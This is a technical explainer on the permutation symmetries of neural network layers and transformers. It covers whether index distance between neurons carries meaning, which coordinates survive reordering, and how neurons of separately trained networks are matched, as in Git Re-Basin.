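# Permutation symmetry and whether neighbourhood between neurons is meaningful in standard networks

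## Why the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary

An artificial neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, one layer at a time. Between the input and output are one or more hidden layers made up of hidden units, usually called neurons. Each neuron holds a single number. To compute it, the network multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them until the outputs fit the data.

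Software stores the weights in tables called weight matrices. Each hidden unit's incoming weights form one row of the matrix before it, and its outgoing weights form one column of the matrix after it.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also contain layers of this kind. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its output back to it. An attention layer moves information between tokens through several attention heads in parallel, each with its own rule for which earlier tokens to read and what to copy from them. A feed-forward layer processes each token separately and is an ordinary hidden layer, with input weights, a nonlinear function, and output weights.

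Each unit in a layer has a row number in the weight matrix, and the difference between two units' row numbers is their index distance. In a standard network, this distance carries no information about what the two units do, so it can't be used to tell whether related abilities sit close together.

### The permutation identity

Take a network with one hidden layer. Write $x$ for the input, $W_1$ for the incoming weights, $W_2$ for the outgoing weights and $f$ for the nonlinear function. The output is $W_2 f(W_1 x)$. Now let $P$ be a permutation matrix, a table of zeros and ones with a single one in each row and column. Multiplying a list by $P$ reorders it, and multiplying by the transpose $P^\top$ restores the old order, so $P^\top P$ is the identity. The claim is that

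$$W_2 P^\top f(P W_1 x) = W_2 f(W_1 x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

Because $f$ acts on each number separately and in the same way, reordering the list before applying $f$ gives the same result as reordering it afterwards: $f(Pz) = P f(z)$. The left side therefore equals $W_2 P^\top P f(W_1 x)$, and $P^\top P$ is the identity. The same holds with biases, provided that each bias moves with its unit. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the same proof without matrices. The output is a sum with one term per hidden unit, and a sum has the same value in any order. This property, the layer's permutation symmetry, has been common knowledge in the field since Robert Hecht-Nielsen described it in 1990.

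A small case shows the bookkeeping. The input is (2, 1), and there are three ReLU units, A, B and C.

| Unit | Incoming weights | Weighted sum | After ReLU | Outgoing weight | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The output is 4 − 1 + 3 = 6. Storing the units in the order C, A, B changes the hidden layer's values from (2, 1, 1) to (1, 2, 1) and the outgoing weights to (3, 2, −1), but the output is still 3 + 4 − 1 = 6. The two orders give the same output for any input. For (1, 3), unit C's sum is −2, ReLU sets it to zero, and both orders give −1.

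The outgoing weights have to move along with the incoming ones. If one reorders only the rows of $W_1$ and leaves the outgoing weights at (2, −1, 3), the output for (2, 1) becomes 2 − 2 + 3 = 3, and the network computes a different function. *Find the Lady* (De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues, 2023) makes this point for image classifiers. Some companies mark their ownership of a network by writing a signature into weights at particular positions. After the neurons are shuffled, the classifier works exactly as before and still contains the signature, but the usual methods can no longer read it because they look for it by position. Measuring which units are "neighbouring" by row number has the same weakness.

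The argument assumes that $f$ acts elementwise, with the same function at every position. If unit A used ReLU and unit C some other function, swapping their weights would send each sum through the wrong function. Using an elementwise function also limits how freely the weights can be changed without changing the network's output. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the possible cases. With no nonlinear function, one can insert any invertible matrix between the two layers and its inverse after it, so units can mix freely and no single unit has a meaning of its own. With a function that only rescales the whole hidden vector according to its length, one can still rotate the hidden layer freely.

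ReLU prevents hidden units from being mixed freely. For example, it turns the hidden sums (1, −1) into (1, 0), but rotating the pair a quarter turn to (1, 1), applying ReLU and rotating back gives (1, −1). According to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), the only invertible linear changes that pass through ReLU are reorderings combined with positive rescalings of single units. One such rescaling doubles A's incoming weights and halves its outgoing one, which leaves its contribution at 4. A ReLU unit's position in the layer and its scale are therefore arbitrary, but it can't be mixed with other units.

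A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ orderings, that is $n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$. The three units above have 6. With several hidden layers the counts multiply, since one can reorder each layer independently. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number at about $10^{3498}$ for a plain network with three layers of 512 units and at $10^{55109}$ for ResNet50, a mid-sized image classifier. (If two units have identical weights, swapping them yields the same table, so the number of distinct versions is a little smaller.) Any two units in a layer are side by side in some orderings and at opposite ends in others. They are adjacent in a fraction $2/n$ of all orderings, or one in 256 for a layer of 512. The claim that "neighbours do similar things" can therefore be true of one version and false of another, even though both give the same output for every input.

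### Whether training prefers an order

Permutation symmetry shows that other orderings of the neurons would work equally well, but it leaves open whether training tends to produce an ordering in which neighbours are alike. Similarly, a dictionary with its entries shuffled would contain the same definitions, yet publishers still print dictionaries in alphabetical order.

Training preserves this symmetry. Suppose two training runs use the same data in the same sequence and start from the same random weights, except that units A, B and C of the first network are in the order C, A, B in the second. Both networks initially compute the same function, so they make the same errors. The gradient, which records how the error would change with each weight, is therefore also the same, except that its entries are in the new order. In a toy example from *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free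 Neural Weight Generation* (Piven, Eitan and colleagues, 2026), the error is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, and swapping the weights (1, 2) to (2, 1) swaps the gradient from (2, 4) to (4, 2). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves every weight a small step against its own gradient entry, so after one step the second network is still the first one with its units in the order C, A, B. The same holds after every later step. If $T$ stands for the whole training procedure and $w$ for the starting weights, then $T(Pw) = P\,T(w)$, where $P$ reorders units along with all their weights.

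Now add the randomness. Standard initialisation draws the weights of all units in a layer from the same distribution, so the start "A, B, C" and the start "C, A, B" are equally likely. Their end points must then be equally likely too. Formally, for any set $S$ of possible trained weights,

$$\Pr(T(w) \in PS) = \Pr(T(P^{-1}w) \in S) = \Pr(T(w) \in S).$$

The first equality holds because training commutes with reordering, and the second holds because initialisation has no preferred order. Statisticians call such a collection exchangeable.

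Versions of this argument have been around for some time. *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs* (2018) worked it out for plain networks under SGD, and *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proved that training is equally likely to arrive at any reordered copy of a given network. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exchangeability in Neural Network Architectures and its Application to Dynamic Pruning*, extended it to convolutional networks and to the inner dimensions of transformer layers. They also showed that the units' activity on any fixed input is exchangeable, which is what a test of neighbourhood needs. Let $s(i,j)$ be any measure of functional similarity between units $i$ and $j$, such as the correlation of their responses over a set of images, that makes no use of the row numbers themselves. Then over training runs

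$$\mathbb{E}[s(i,j)] = \mathbb{E}[s(k,l)] \quad \text{for all pairs } i \neq j,\ k \neq l \text{ in the layer.}$$

The average similarity between two units cannot depend on how far apart their indices are, so units 1 and 2 are, on average, exactly as similar as units 1 and 500. That average may well be high, for instance if the layer is full of near-duplicates, because exchangeable units need not be independent.

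Most language models train with Adam rather than plain SGD. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and of its square, and uses them to set a separate step size for every weight. Lau and Su (2026), in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, criticise Adam for ignoring the structure of weight matrices, but this does not affect the argument above about reordering. Singh (2026) explains in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that squaring the entries of a list commutes with reordering them, meaning that either order of operations gives the same result, but does not commute with rotation. *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) states that, among all rotations and reflections of the weights, Adam commutes only with those that reorder coordinates, flip signs, or both. Muon, a newer optimiser that works on whole matrices,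 also commutes with rotations, and therefore with reordering.

The result rests on assumptions that Piven and colleagues spell out. The initial distribution must not favour any unit. Independent draws satisfy this, and Yi and colleagues note that orthogonal initialisation does too, even though its draws depend on one another. The optimiser's running averages must start at zero, settings such as the learning rate must be the same for all interchangeable weights, and neither the loss nor the stopping rule may refer to particular row numbers. Ordinary training meets these conditions. Fine-tuning preserves the result because it is more training of the same sort.

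The order of inputs and outputs is not arbitrary, because each pixel has a fixed place in the picture and each output has a fixed label. In the first weight matrix, one can therefore reorder the rows but not the columns, which correspond to the inputs. In a convolutional network, the unit is a channel, the map produced by applying one small filter at every position in the picture. The order of the channels is arbitrary, but the order of positions within each map is not, because neighbouring positions cover neighbouring parts of the image.

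The symmetry argument does not guarantee that adjacent neurons in a single trained network will look unrelated. A layer of 512 units has 511 adjacent pairs, and some of them will be strikingly alike by chance. Piven and colleagues point out that even a large collection of trained networks need not look symmetric, because the symmetry is a property of the distribution, not of any sample from it. The argument does imply that, given the units a training run has produced, every order of them was equally likely. An apparent pattern among neighbours in one network is therefore a draw from the patterns that random shuffling would produce, which makes shuffling the natural null comparison.

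There is a bit of indirect evidence that trained networks behave as the theory predicts. Yi and colleagues built a method that saves computation by adding up the first 32 terms of a unit's weighted sum, in stored order, and skipping the rest if the full sum already looks certain to be negative, because ReLU would turn it into zero anyway. This makes sense only if the first 32 terms are a fair sample of them all. On four models, including the language model OPT-1.3B, the method removed 11 to 26 percent of the arithmetic in the layers counted, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, they tuned the cut-off separately for each layer, which could hide a modest bias in the order.

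Some designs treat units differently, and for them the argument fails or weakens. Piven and colleagues give the example of a dropout mask (a choice of units to silence during training) that stays fixed throughout. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) lists others: layers with some weights frozen at random values, sparse layers in which each unit lacks certain connections, and skip connections that add unit 7 of one layer directly to unit 7 of the next. Its analysis suggests that these designs often distinguish units less than they seem to. When the data vary in only a few directions, a unit can recover a missing input from correlated ones, so the units remain practically interchangeable. Large frozen weights distinguish units more effectively and can lead separate training runs to assign the same feature to the same unit.

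Freezing some of a unit's weights gives it an identity, but doesn't give it meaningful neighbours. If the frozen weights of units 7 and 8 are independent random draws, there is no reason to expect unit 8 to resemble unit 7 more than unit 300. Row numbers are meaningful only if the design or training makes the distance between units matter, as in topographic networks, which are deliberately given a spatial layout.

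The order is also not arbitrary if somebody sorted the units after training, which is easy to overlook. Yi and colleagues sorted the channels in their pruned image classifiers, putting those with the fewest remaining weights first. Index distance in such a file reflects the sorting.

### Distances that survive reordering

In the cortex, unlike in a standard network layer, a neuron's position is physical. Cells a fraction of a millimetre apart in the visual cortex of a cat or a monkey often respond to edges of similar orientation, and neighbouring patches of cortex often handle neighbouring parts of the visual field. A long connection takes up space and uses energy, and cells grow and signal within a local environment. In a standard network layer, a weight to unit 500 takes the same memory and computation as a weight to unit 2, so the question neuroscientists ask about location has no direct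 counterpart.

A meaningful notion of neighbourhood needs a distance other than position in the layer, and at a minimum that distance must stay the same when the layer is reordered. Depth distance, the number of layers between two components, meets this requirement because reordering within layers never moves a unit to another layer. Membership of the same attention head also meets it, because renumbering the heads does not change which components share one. Weight-graph distance treats the network as a graph, with units as points and the sizes of the weights as the strengths of the links. Strongly linked units count as close, and each unit keeps its links when the layer is reordered. Activation-space distance ignores position and compares directions in the space of a layer's activity, so two features are close if their directions nearly coincide.

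## What can be reordered in a transformer and what cannot

The architecture determines which distances stay the same under reordering, so a test of neighbourhood starts by listing the network's coordinates and the function-preserving changes that each one allows. A change to the weights is function-preserving if it leaves the output the same for every input. If such changes can move a unit to any row of its matrix, the row number is uninformative. Attention head and layer are candidates for a meaningful neighbourhood if no such change can move a unit out of them.

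As a step towards merging separately trained models, Li and Shen (2026) list these changes part by part in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. The formulas below mostly follow their notation, in which the tokens' vectors are the rows of a table $X$, so weights multiply from the right.

### Feed-forward units

A feed-forward layer computes $f(XW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$, so the permutation identity for a single hidden layer applies to it. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) sets out a hierarchy of symmetries, of which only reordering applies to layers with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers. A ReLU unit can also be split into two units with the same outgoing weights as the original and its incoming weights scaled to 30 and 70 percent, and together they contribute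 the same output as the original.

Many language models use a gated layer instead:

$$\mathrm{GLU}(X) = \big(f(XW_{\text{gate}}) \odot XW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Each unit now has two sets of incoming weights, one for a gate and one for a value, and both must move with it when the units change order. The value weights can also be multiplied by any nonzero number if the outgoing weights are divided by the same number. For example, a unit with gate 0.5, value 4 and outgoing weight 3 contributes 0.5 × 4 × 3 = 6. Multiplying its value weights by −2 and dividing its outgoing weight by −2 gives 0.5 × (−8) × (−1.5), which is still 6. The gate weights cannot be rescaled this way, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) explains, because doubling the input of the usual gate function (SiLU) does not double its output.

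This matters to anyone who measures units by the size of their weights, because the outgoing weight can take any nonzero size while its product with the value weights stays fixed. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that gradients are also affected. Scaling a head's query weights up and its key weights down changes their gradients in opposite directions, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can differ between two copies of a network that compute the same function.

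Reordering neurons before training gives the same result as reordering them afterwards, but this is not true of these rescalings. According to *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), no standard optimiser follows an equivalent path after such a rescaling. The scales in a trained network therefore depend partly on the optimiser and the starting weights.

### Heads and the channels inside them

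For each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, each a short vector of $d_h$ channels. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head uses them to average the values. An output matrix then writes the average into the residual stream. With $h$ heads, the layer's output is

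$$\mathrm{MHA}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_{Q,i}\,(XW_{K,i})^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) XW_{V,i}\,W_{O,i}$$

An attention layer's output is a sum over heads, so the heads can be put in any order as long as each head's four matrices move together. Twelve heads can be ordered in about 479 million ways. Heads 3 and 4 are therefore no closer to each other than heads 3 and 11 in any sense that affects the network's computation.

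The channels inside a head are even less fixed than feed-forward units, because no elementwise function separates the query weights from the key weights. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $W_Q$ by $W_QM$ and $W_K$ by $W_KM^{-\top}$ (the inverse transpose) leaves every score unchanged. For example, the query (3, 1) and the key (2, 4) give a score of 6 + 4 = 10. One choice of $M$ adds the first query channel to the second and subtracts the second key channel from the first. The query becomes (3, 4), the key becomes (−2, 4), and the score is −6 + 16 = 10. The first channel's contribution changes from 6 to −6, but the head's output stays the same. Similarly, replacing $W_V$ by $W_VM$ and $W_O$ by $M^{-1}W_O$ leaves the output unchanged.

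None of these changes affects the products $W_QW_K^\top$, which determines where the head attends, and $W_VW_O$, which determines what it copies. Comparisons between heads should use these products or the head's behaviour, never single channels. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculated that this redundancy accounts for half of an attention layer's parameters with one head, and a fraction $1/(2H)$ with $H$ heads of the usual size, or about 4 percent with twelve.

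*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that rules out moving a channel from one head to another in a single attention layer without changing the function it computes. If all the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same query-key product, then any two sets of weights that compute the same function differ only by a reordering of heads and invertible maps inside them. Almost all weights meet these conditions. The exception is when two heads attend to exactly the same places. Parts of what they copy can then be moved between them, since only the sum reaches the residual stream. Otherwise, the function determines which channels belong to the same head, though whether a head does one job is a separate, empirical question.

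### Rotary pairs and shared keys

Two features of current language models restrict these freedoms, and both make some positions informative.

Rotary position encoding tells a transformer how far apart two tokens are. It groups a head's query and key channels into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between the tokens at positions $m$ and $n$ becomes, up to the usual scaling,

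$$x_m W_Q\, R_{m-n}\, W_K^\top x_n^\top$$

where $R_{m-n}$ contains the rotations for that distance. Inserting $M$ now gives $W_Q M R_{m-n} M^{-1} W_K^\top$, and $M$ cancels only if it commutes with every rotation. Tran and colleagues proved that, again for almost all weights, this leaves one rotation and one scale per pair. In a head with 128 channels, the query-key freedom falls from 16,384 numbers to 128. Values and outputs keep theirs, because no rotation stands between them.

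In rotary position embeddings, each pair of channels rotates at its own speed. With 128 channels and the standard settings, the first pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the last about every 54,000. No function-preserving change can swap two pairs, so the pair number carries information, and pairs with neighbouring numbers rotate at similar speeds. The stored channel number alone doesn't identify the pair, because some software pairs channel 1 with channel 2 and some pairs it with channel 65.

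Google's Gemma 4 models rotate only some of the pairs of channels in the layers that attend to the whole text. A technical blog post, *Gemma 4* (2026), gives the share as a quarter, while documentation for a Facebook Research model library gives it as half. The unrotated pairs have no rotation speed, so they have no order. However, Gemma 4 also normalises queries and keys, which limits how freely channels can mix.

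In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. A change to the shared keys affects every query head in the group, so all of them have to compensate with the same matrix. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) proves that, under conditions like those above, the only small changes that preserve such a layer's function are one query-key map and one value-output map per group. One can still reorder the query heads within a group and swap whole groups of equal size, but moving a single query head to another group would give it the wrong keys. With eight query heads in two groups of four, 1,152 of the 40,320 possible orders preserve the layer's function.

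This can produce a false positive in a test based on head numbers. Software usually stores a group's query heads next to each other. With 32 query heads in eight groups, 24 of the 31 adjacent pairs share keys and values, compared with about 10 percent of all pairs. If sharing makes heads more alike, neighbouring heads will look alike on average, but the cause is the group and not the distance. A fair null comparison shuffles heads within groups and shuffles whole groups. (Developers can also convert a finished model to this design, in which case they choose which heads share.)

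### The residual stream

Before a layer reads the residual stream, it normalises each token's vector. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each dimension by a learned gain. The gains single out dimensions, but one can absorb them into the next weight matrix. If $\gamma$ is the list of gains,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}_\gamma(X)\,W = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(X)\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W$$

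What remains depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. Layer $\ell$ then computes

$$X_{\ell+1} = X_\ell + F_\ell(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(X_\ell))$$

We can multiply every matrix that writes to the stream, including the token embedding table, by any rotation or reflection $G$ on the right, and every matrix that reads from it by $G^\top$ on the left, without changing the final output. Each layer undoes $G$ when it reads and reapplies it when it writes. The whole stream can also change scale, because normalisation removes the scale before each layer reads. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean across dimensions, and Li and Shen show how to absorb that step.

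All layers must use the same $G$ because each layer adds its output to the existing stream. If layer 7 wrote in rotated coordinates while the stream kept the old ones, the sum would combine unrelated numbers. The choice of axes is arbitrary, but dimension 300 is the same coordinate in layer 2 and in layer 20, so directions in the stream can be compared across layers.

There are two qualifications. First, some designs also normalise a layer's output, and no matrix follows that could absorb the gain. The dimensions can still be reordered if the gains are reordered with them, but the stream generally cannot be rotated. Second, a trained stream can have special axes even where the architecture has none, because Adam does not commute with rotations. Dimension 300 could well be unusual, then, but its position next to dimension 301 is still arbitrary.

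### Why layers keep their place

Heads run in parallel and the network adds up their outputs, but layers run in sequence, each working on what the previous ones have produced. If one layer adds 1 to its input and the next doubles its input, 3 becomes 8. In the other order, it becomes 7. Swapping the weights of two layers is therefore not an exact symmetry, except in special cases such as two identical layers.

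In some models, some layers can't be swapped because their weights have different shapes. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* describes the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 as having 60 layers, in a repeating pattern of five that attend only to recent text and one that attends to all of it. A diagram from AI Engineer, a conference series, shows that Gemma 4's first kind of layer has key and value heads of 256 channels, with two query heads per group, while the second has heads of 512 channels, with eight query heads per group.

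A stronger claim would be that a network's input-output function determines which layer each component belongs to. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) proves this for a simplified network of sequential single-head attention layers, without a mask, residual stream or feed-forward layers. For almost all weights, the function determines every layer's attention scores, expressed in the coordinates of the original input, and the order of the layers.

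The proof uses inputs whose tokens differ only by a small amount $\varepsilon$. A softmax attention layer shifts the tokens' average by an amount of order $\varepsilon^2$ and shrinks their differences to order $\varepsilon^3$. The second layer therefore shifts the average by order $\varepsilon^6$, the third by $\varepsilon^{18}$, and layer $i$ by $\varepsilon^{2\cdot 3^{i-1}}$, so a layer's depth can be determined from the size of its shift. In practice the shifts soon become negligible. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the third layer's is about $10^{-18}$. A residual stream would carry the original differences forward and prevent this shrinking, so the proof does not extend directly to ordinary transformers.

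Tran and colleagues know of no complete list of symmetries across the layers of a deep transformer. For plain networks, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) cites proofs that the function a network computes determines its weights, up to known symmetries, if the nonlinearity is tanh or sigmoid-like, but only partial results for ReLU. A ReLU network's output consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) warns that in deeper networks the same crease might be attributable to different layers. So there could be unusual weights for which something attributed to layer 4 can equally well be attributed to another layer. In a given trained network, though, the layer number is well defined, and reordering units or heads doesn't change it.

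### Other designs in which position is real

In a convolutional layer, distance along the image axes is meaningful because a 3 × 3 filter, for example, combines each pixel with its eight neighbours. Shuffling the pixels would put unrelated ones under the filter, and no change to its nine weights could repair that. The channels have no such order, since the filter sums its results over all of them. In a transformer, the corresponding meaningful axis is token order, which the position encoding supplies.

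Some networks split a layer into separate branches with no connections between them. Moving a channel to another branch would connect it to different inputs and outputs, so one can reorder channels only within a branch, or exchange whole branches of the same design. A channel's branch is therefore informative in principle, and in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the two branches specialised. Mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks called experts, are similar. One can reorder the experts along with the weights that select them, but cannot move a unit from one expert to another.

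Group normalisation ties channels together more weakly. It divides them into consecutive blocks, say 32 channels into four blocks of eight, and standardises each block by its own mean and spread. If weights and gains move with their channels, exchanging channels 1 and 8 has no effect, but exchanging channels 8 and 9 changes the statistics of two blocks and so alters the output. As with grouped queries, a shuffle for the null comparison has to keep channels from the same block together.

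Training can also impose an order on units that the architecture treats alike. *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (Rippel, Gelbart and Adams, 2014) does this by drawing a random cut-off $b$ at each training step and switching off every unit after the $b$-th. Unit 1 is always on, while unit 10 is on only when the cut-off is 10 or more, which happens about 39 percent of the time with one plausible setting. The network performs best when the earliest units carry the most useful information. The permutation identity still holds for the full layer, but reordering the units changes what the shortened versions compute. Because training includes the errors of those shortened versions, reordered copies of a trained network are no longer equally likely outcomes.

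The resulting order is known exactly for a linear network, studied by Rippel and colleagues, that compresses data into a few numbers and reconstructs the data from them. Without the rule, any invertible mixture of the hidden units works equally well. With the rule, and with the units' directions constrained to be perpendicular and of unit length, the single best solution is principal component analysis: unit 1 captures the direction in which the data vary most, unit 2 the next, and so on. This orders the units by importance, but neighbours need not do similar things, because principal components are uncorrelated and units 1 and 2 are therefore no more correlated than units 1 and 50.

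Later methods of this kind, called Matryoshka after the nested Russian dolls, often use only a few fixed cut-offs. The order of units then matters only between the blocks that the cut-offs define. If a layer has cut-offs at 128 and 256, units 5 and 120 are always kept or dropped together, so they remain interchangeable. Units 120 and 130 are not interchangeable, because the cut-off at 128 keeps the first and drops the second.

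Google applied the idea to whole language models in Gemma 3n. Jawade's *Understanding MatFormer* describes how the smaller version, E2B, is part of the larger E4B and shares its weights. In that model, whether a unit belongs to the smaller network is informative. In a recent example from text search, *Matryoshka Hash Representations for Model-Aware Compact Semantic Retrieval* (Xiao, 2026) describes a model that stores each document as a string of bits whose beginning can be searched on its own. Training all lengths together made the full-length code worse, so Xiao trained the full code first and adapted the shorter ones afterwards.

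The table lists which reorderings each component allows. "Yes" means that the position is well defined and could carry information about function, but a test is still needed to show whether it does.

| Component | Changes that preserve the output | Index informative? | Group informative? | Layer informative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward unit | Reordering; rescaling of the value in gated layers | No | Only with experts or branches | Yes |
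| Attention head | Reordering | No | Yes, if heads share keys and values | Yes |
| Query-key channel, no rotary encoding | Any invertible map within the head | No | Yes: its head | Yes |
| Query-key channel, rotary encoding | One rotation and one scale per pair | Yes: the pair's speed | Yes: its head | Yes |
| Value-output channel | Any invertible map within the head or sharing group | No | Yes: its head or sharing group | Yes |
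| Residual-stream dimension | One rotation and scale for all layers, once gains are absorbed | No | No | No: all layers share the dimensions |
| Convolutional channel | Reordering | No | Yes, with branches or normalisation groups | Yes |
| Position in an image | No free reordering | Yes: distance in the image | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Unit ordered by nested dropout | Reordering, but only at full width | Yes: importance | Yes: its block, if cut-offs are few | Yes |
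| Whole layer | No general exchange known | Yes: depth | Yes, if layers differ in kind | Not applicable |

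## Matching the neurons of two separately trained networks

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starts usually end up about equally accurate, yet their weight matrices look unrelated. Part of the difference may be only the order of their neurons. If both networks learn a unit that responds to vertical edges, it might be in row 12 of one and row 430 of the other. Matching tries to find such pairs in two networks of the same design by searching for the reordering of one network's neurons that brings it closest to the other.

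### The assignment problem

The three-unit layer has units A1, A2 and A3 with incoming weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). A second network has units B1, B2 and B3 with incoming weights (0.9, −1.1), (1.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). A simple measure of two units' similarity is the dot product of their incoming weights.

| | B1 (0.9, −1.1) | B2 (1.1, 0.1) | B3 (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (1, 0) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
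| A2 (0, 1) | −1.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A3 (1, −1) | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.8 |

A matching picks one entry from every row and every column, and its score is their sum. The stored order picks the diagonal and scores 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The best matching pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B3 and A3 with B1, and scores 1.1 + 0.9 + 2.0 = 4.0. In general, with $a_i$ and $b_j$ for the units' weights, one looks for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that solves

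$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i a_i \cdot b_{\pi(i)}$$

This also minimises the squared distance between the two sets of weights, because $\|a-b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 - 2\,a\cdot b$ and reordering affects only the last term. In the example, the distance falls from 7.66 to 0.06. Finding the best pairing is a linear assignment problem. A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ possible pairings, but standard algorithms find the best one in time roughly proportional to $n^3$.

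Matching the units first changes the result of averaging the two networks. Suppose that A's outgoing weights are 2, −1 and 3, as before, and that partners in A and B have the same outgoing weight. Averaging partners gives units with incoming weights (1.05, 0.05), (0.05, 0.95) and (0.95, −1.05), all close to units in both networks. Averaging in the stored order gives (0.95, −0.55), (0.55, 0.55) and (0.55, −0.05), with outgoing weights 2.5, 0.5 and 1. The unit (0.55, 0.55) is unlike any unit in either network, and (0.55, −0.05) points almost the same way as A1 and B2 but is only about half as large. For the input (0, 1), network A outputs −1 and network B outputs −0.7. The matched average outputs −0.85, halfway between them, while the stored-order average outputs 0.275, which has the wrong sign.

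### From one layer to a whole network

In a deeper network the layers depend on each other, because reordering the units of one layer also reorders the columns of the next weight matrix. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best combination of orders is NP-hard with more than one hidden layer, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

Their weight-matching algorithm therefore improves one layer at a time. It begins with B in its stored order, picks a hidden layer at random and holds the other layers fixed. For every pair of units, one from each network, it adds the dot product of their incoming weights to the dot product of their outgoing weights. Written as a table for layer $\ell$, with $P$ for the current order of B's other layers, this is

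$$W^A_{\ell} P_{\ell-1} (W^B_{\ell})^\top + (W^A_{\ell+1})^\top P_{\ell+1} W^B_{\ell+1}$$

The algorithm solves the assignment problem for that table, reorders the layer and moves on to another layer, until a full pass changes nothing. In the small example, counting the outgoing weights raises the best score to 18.0, compared with 1.2 for the stored order. The total score never falls and the number of orders is finite, so the search must end, but it may end at an order that changing two layers together could still improve. The algorithm takes seconds to a few minutes and needs no data.

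Activation matching compares units by their activity instead of their weights. One runs the same inputs through both networks, records each unit's activity, and fills the table with the product or correlation of the records for each pair of units. The matching in one layer no longer depends on the matching in the others, so one can solve each layer exactly. This is closer to functional similarity, since units with different weights can respond alike when their inputs are correlated. However, the result depends on the chosen inputs.

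Both methods return a partner for every unit, even when no good match exists. Matched pairs will also look more alike than random pairs, even in networks with nothing in common, because the algorithm chose them for their similarity. A fairer null comparison is to run the same matching against an untrained network and measure the pairs' similarity on inputs not used for the matching.

### Git Re-Basin and the loss barrier

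Most of the literature judges a matching by what happens when one blends the networks. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two sets of weights and $L$ is the loss (the error that training minimises), the loss barrier is

$$\max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} \Big[ L(\lambda\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\theta_B) - \lambda L(\theta_A) - (1-\lambda)L(\theta_B) \Big]$$

If the barrier is about zero, the networks are linearly mode connected, meaning every blend on the straight line between them works about as well as they do. Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most networks trained by SGD are connected this way once their units are in the right order.

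Ainsworth and colleagues tested the conjecture in 2022 on pairs of image classifiers trained from different random starts and with different data orders. For plain networks that read handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), matching removed the barrier, and the blend had a lower test loss than either original. For ResNet-20, a small convolutional network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, matching failed at ordinary width but removed the barrier once the layers were much wider. On the larger ImageNet dataset, matching cut the barrier by 67 percent. A failed matching doesn't refute the conjecture, because there are too many neuron orders to check them all and a better one may exist.

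These results suggest that separate training runs produce many of the same units but store them in different positions. Ainsworth and colleagues could not connect networks early in training, even after matching their units, and they constructed weights by hand that no reordering can connect. These findings tie the recurrence of units to training, since the architecture alone doesn't guarantee it.

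Some units may lack a close counterpart even when the barrier is zero. Theus and colleagues cite an analysis in which weight matching works by aligning the dominant directions of the weight matrices. Units that contribute little to those directions could be poorly matched without much effect on the blend.

### Why reordering is not enough in transformers

Feed-forward units in a transformer read from the residual stream, and function-preserving changes to the weights can rotate that stream as well as reorder its dimensions. Suppose network A writes two features along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while network B writes them along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Rotating B's stream by 45 degrees aligns its directions with A's, but swapping its two dimensions does not. Before this rotation, a unit in A and its counterpart in B have different incoming weights even though they read the same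 feature.

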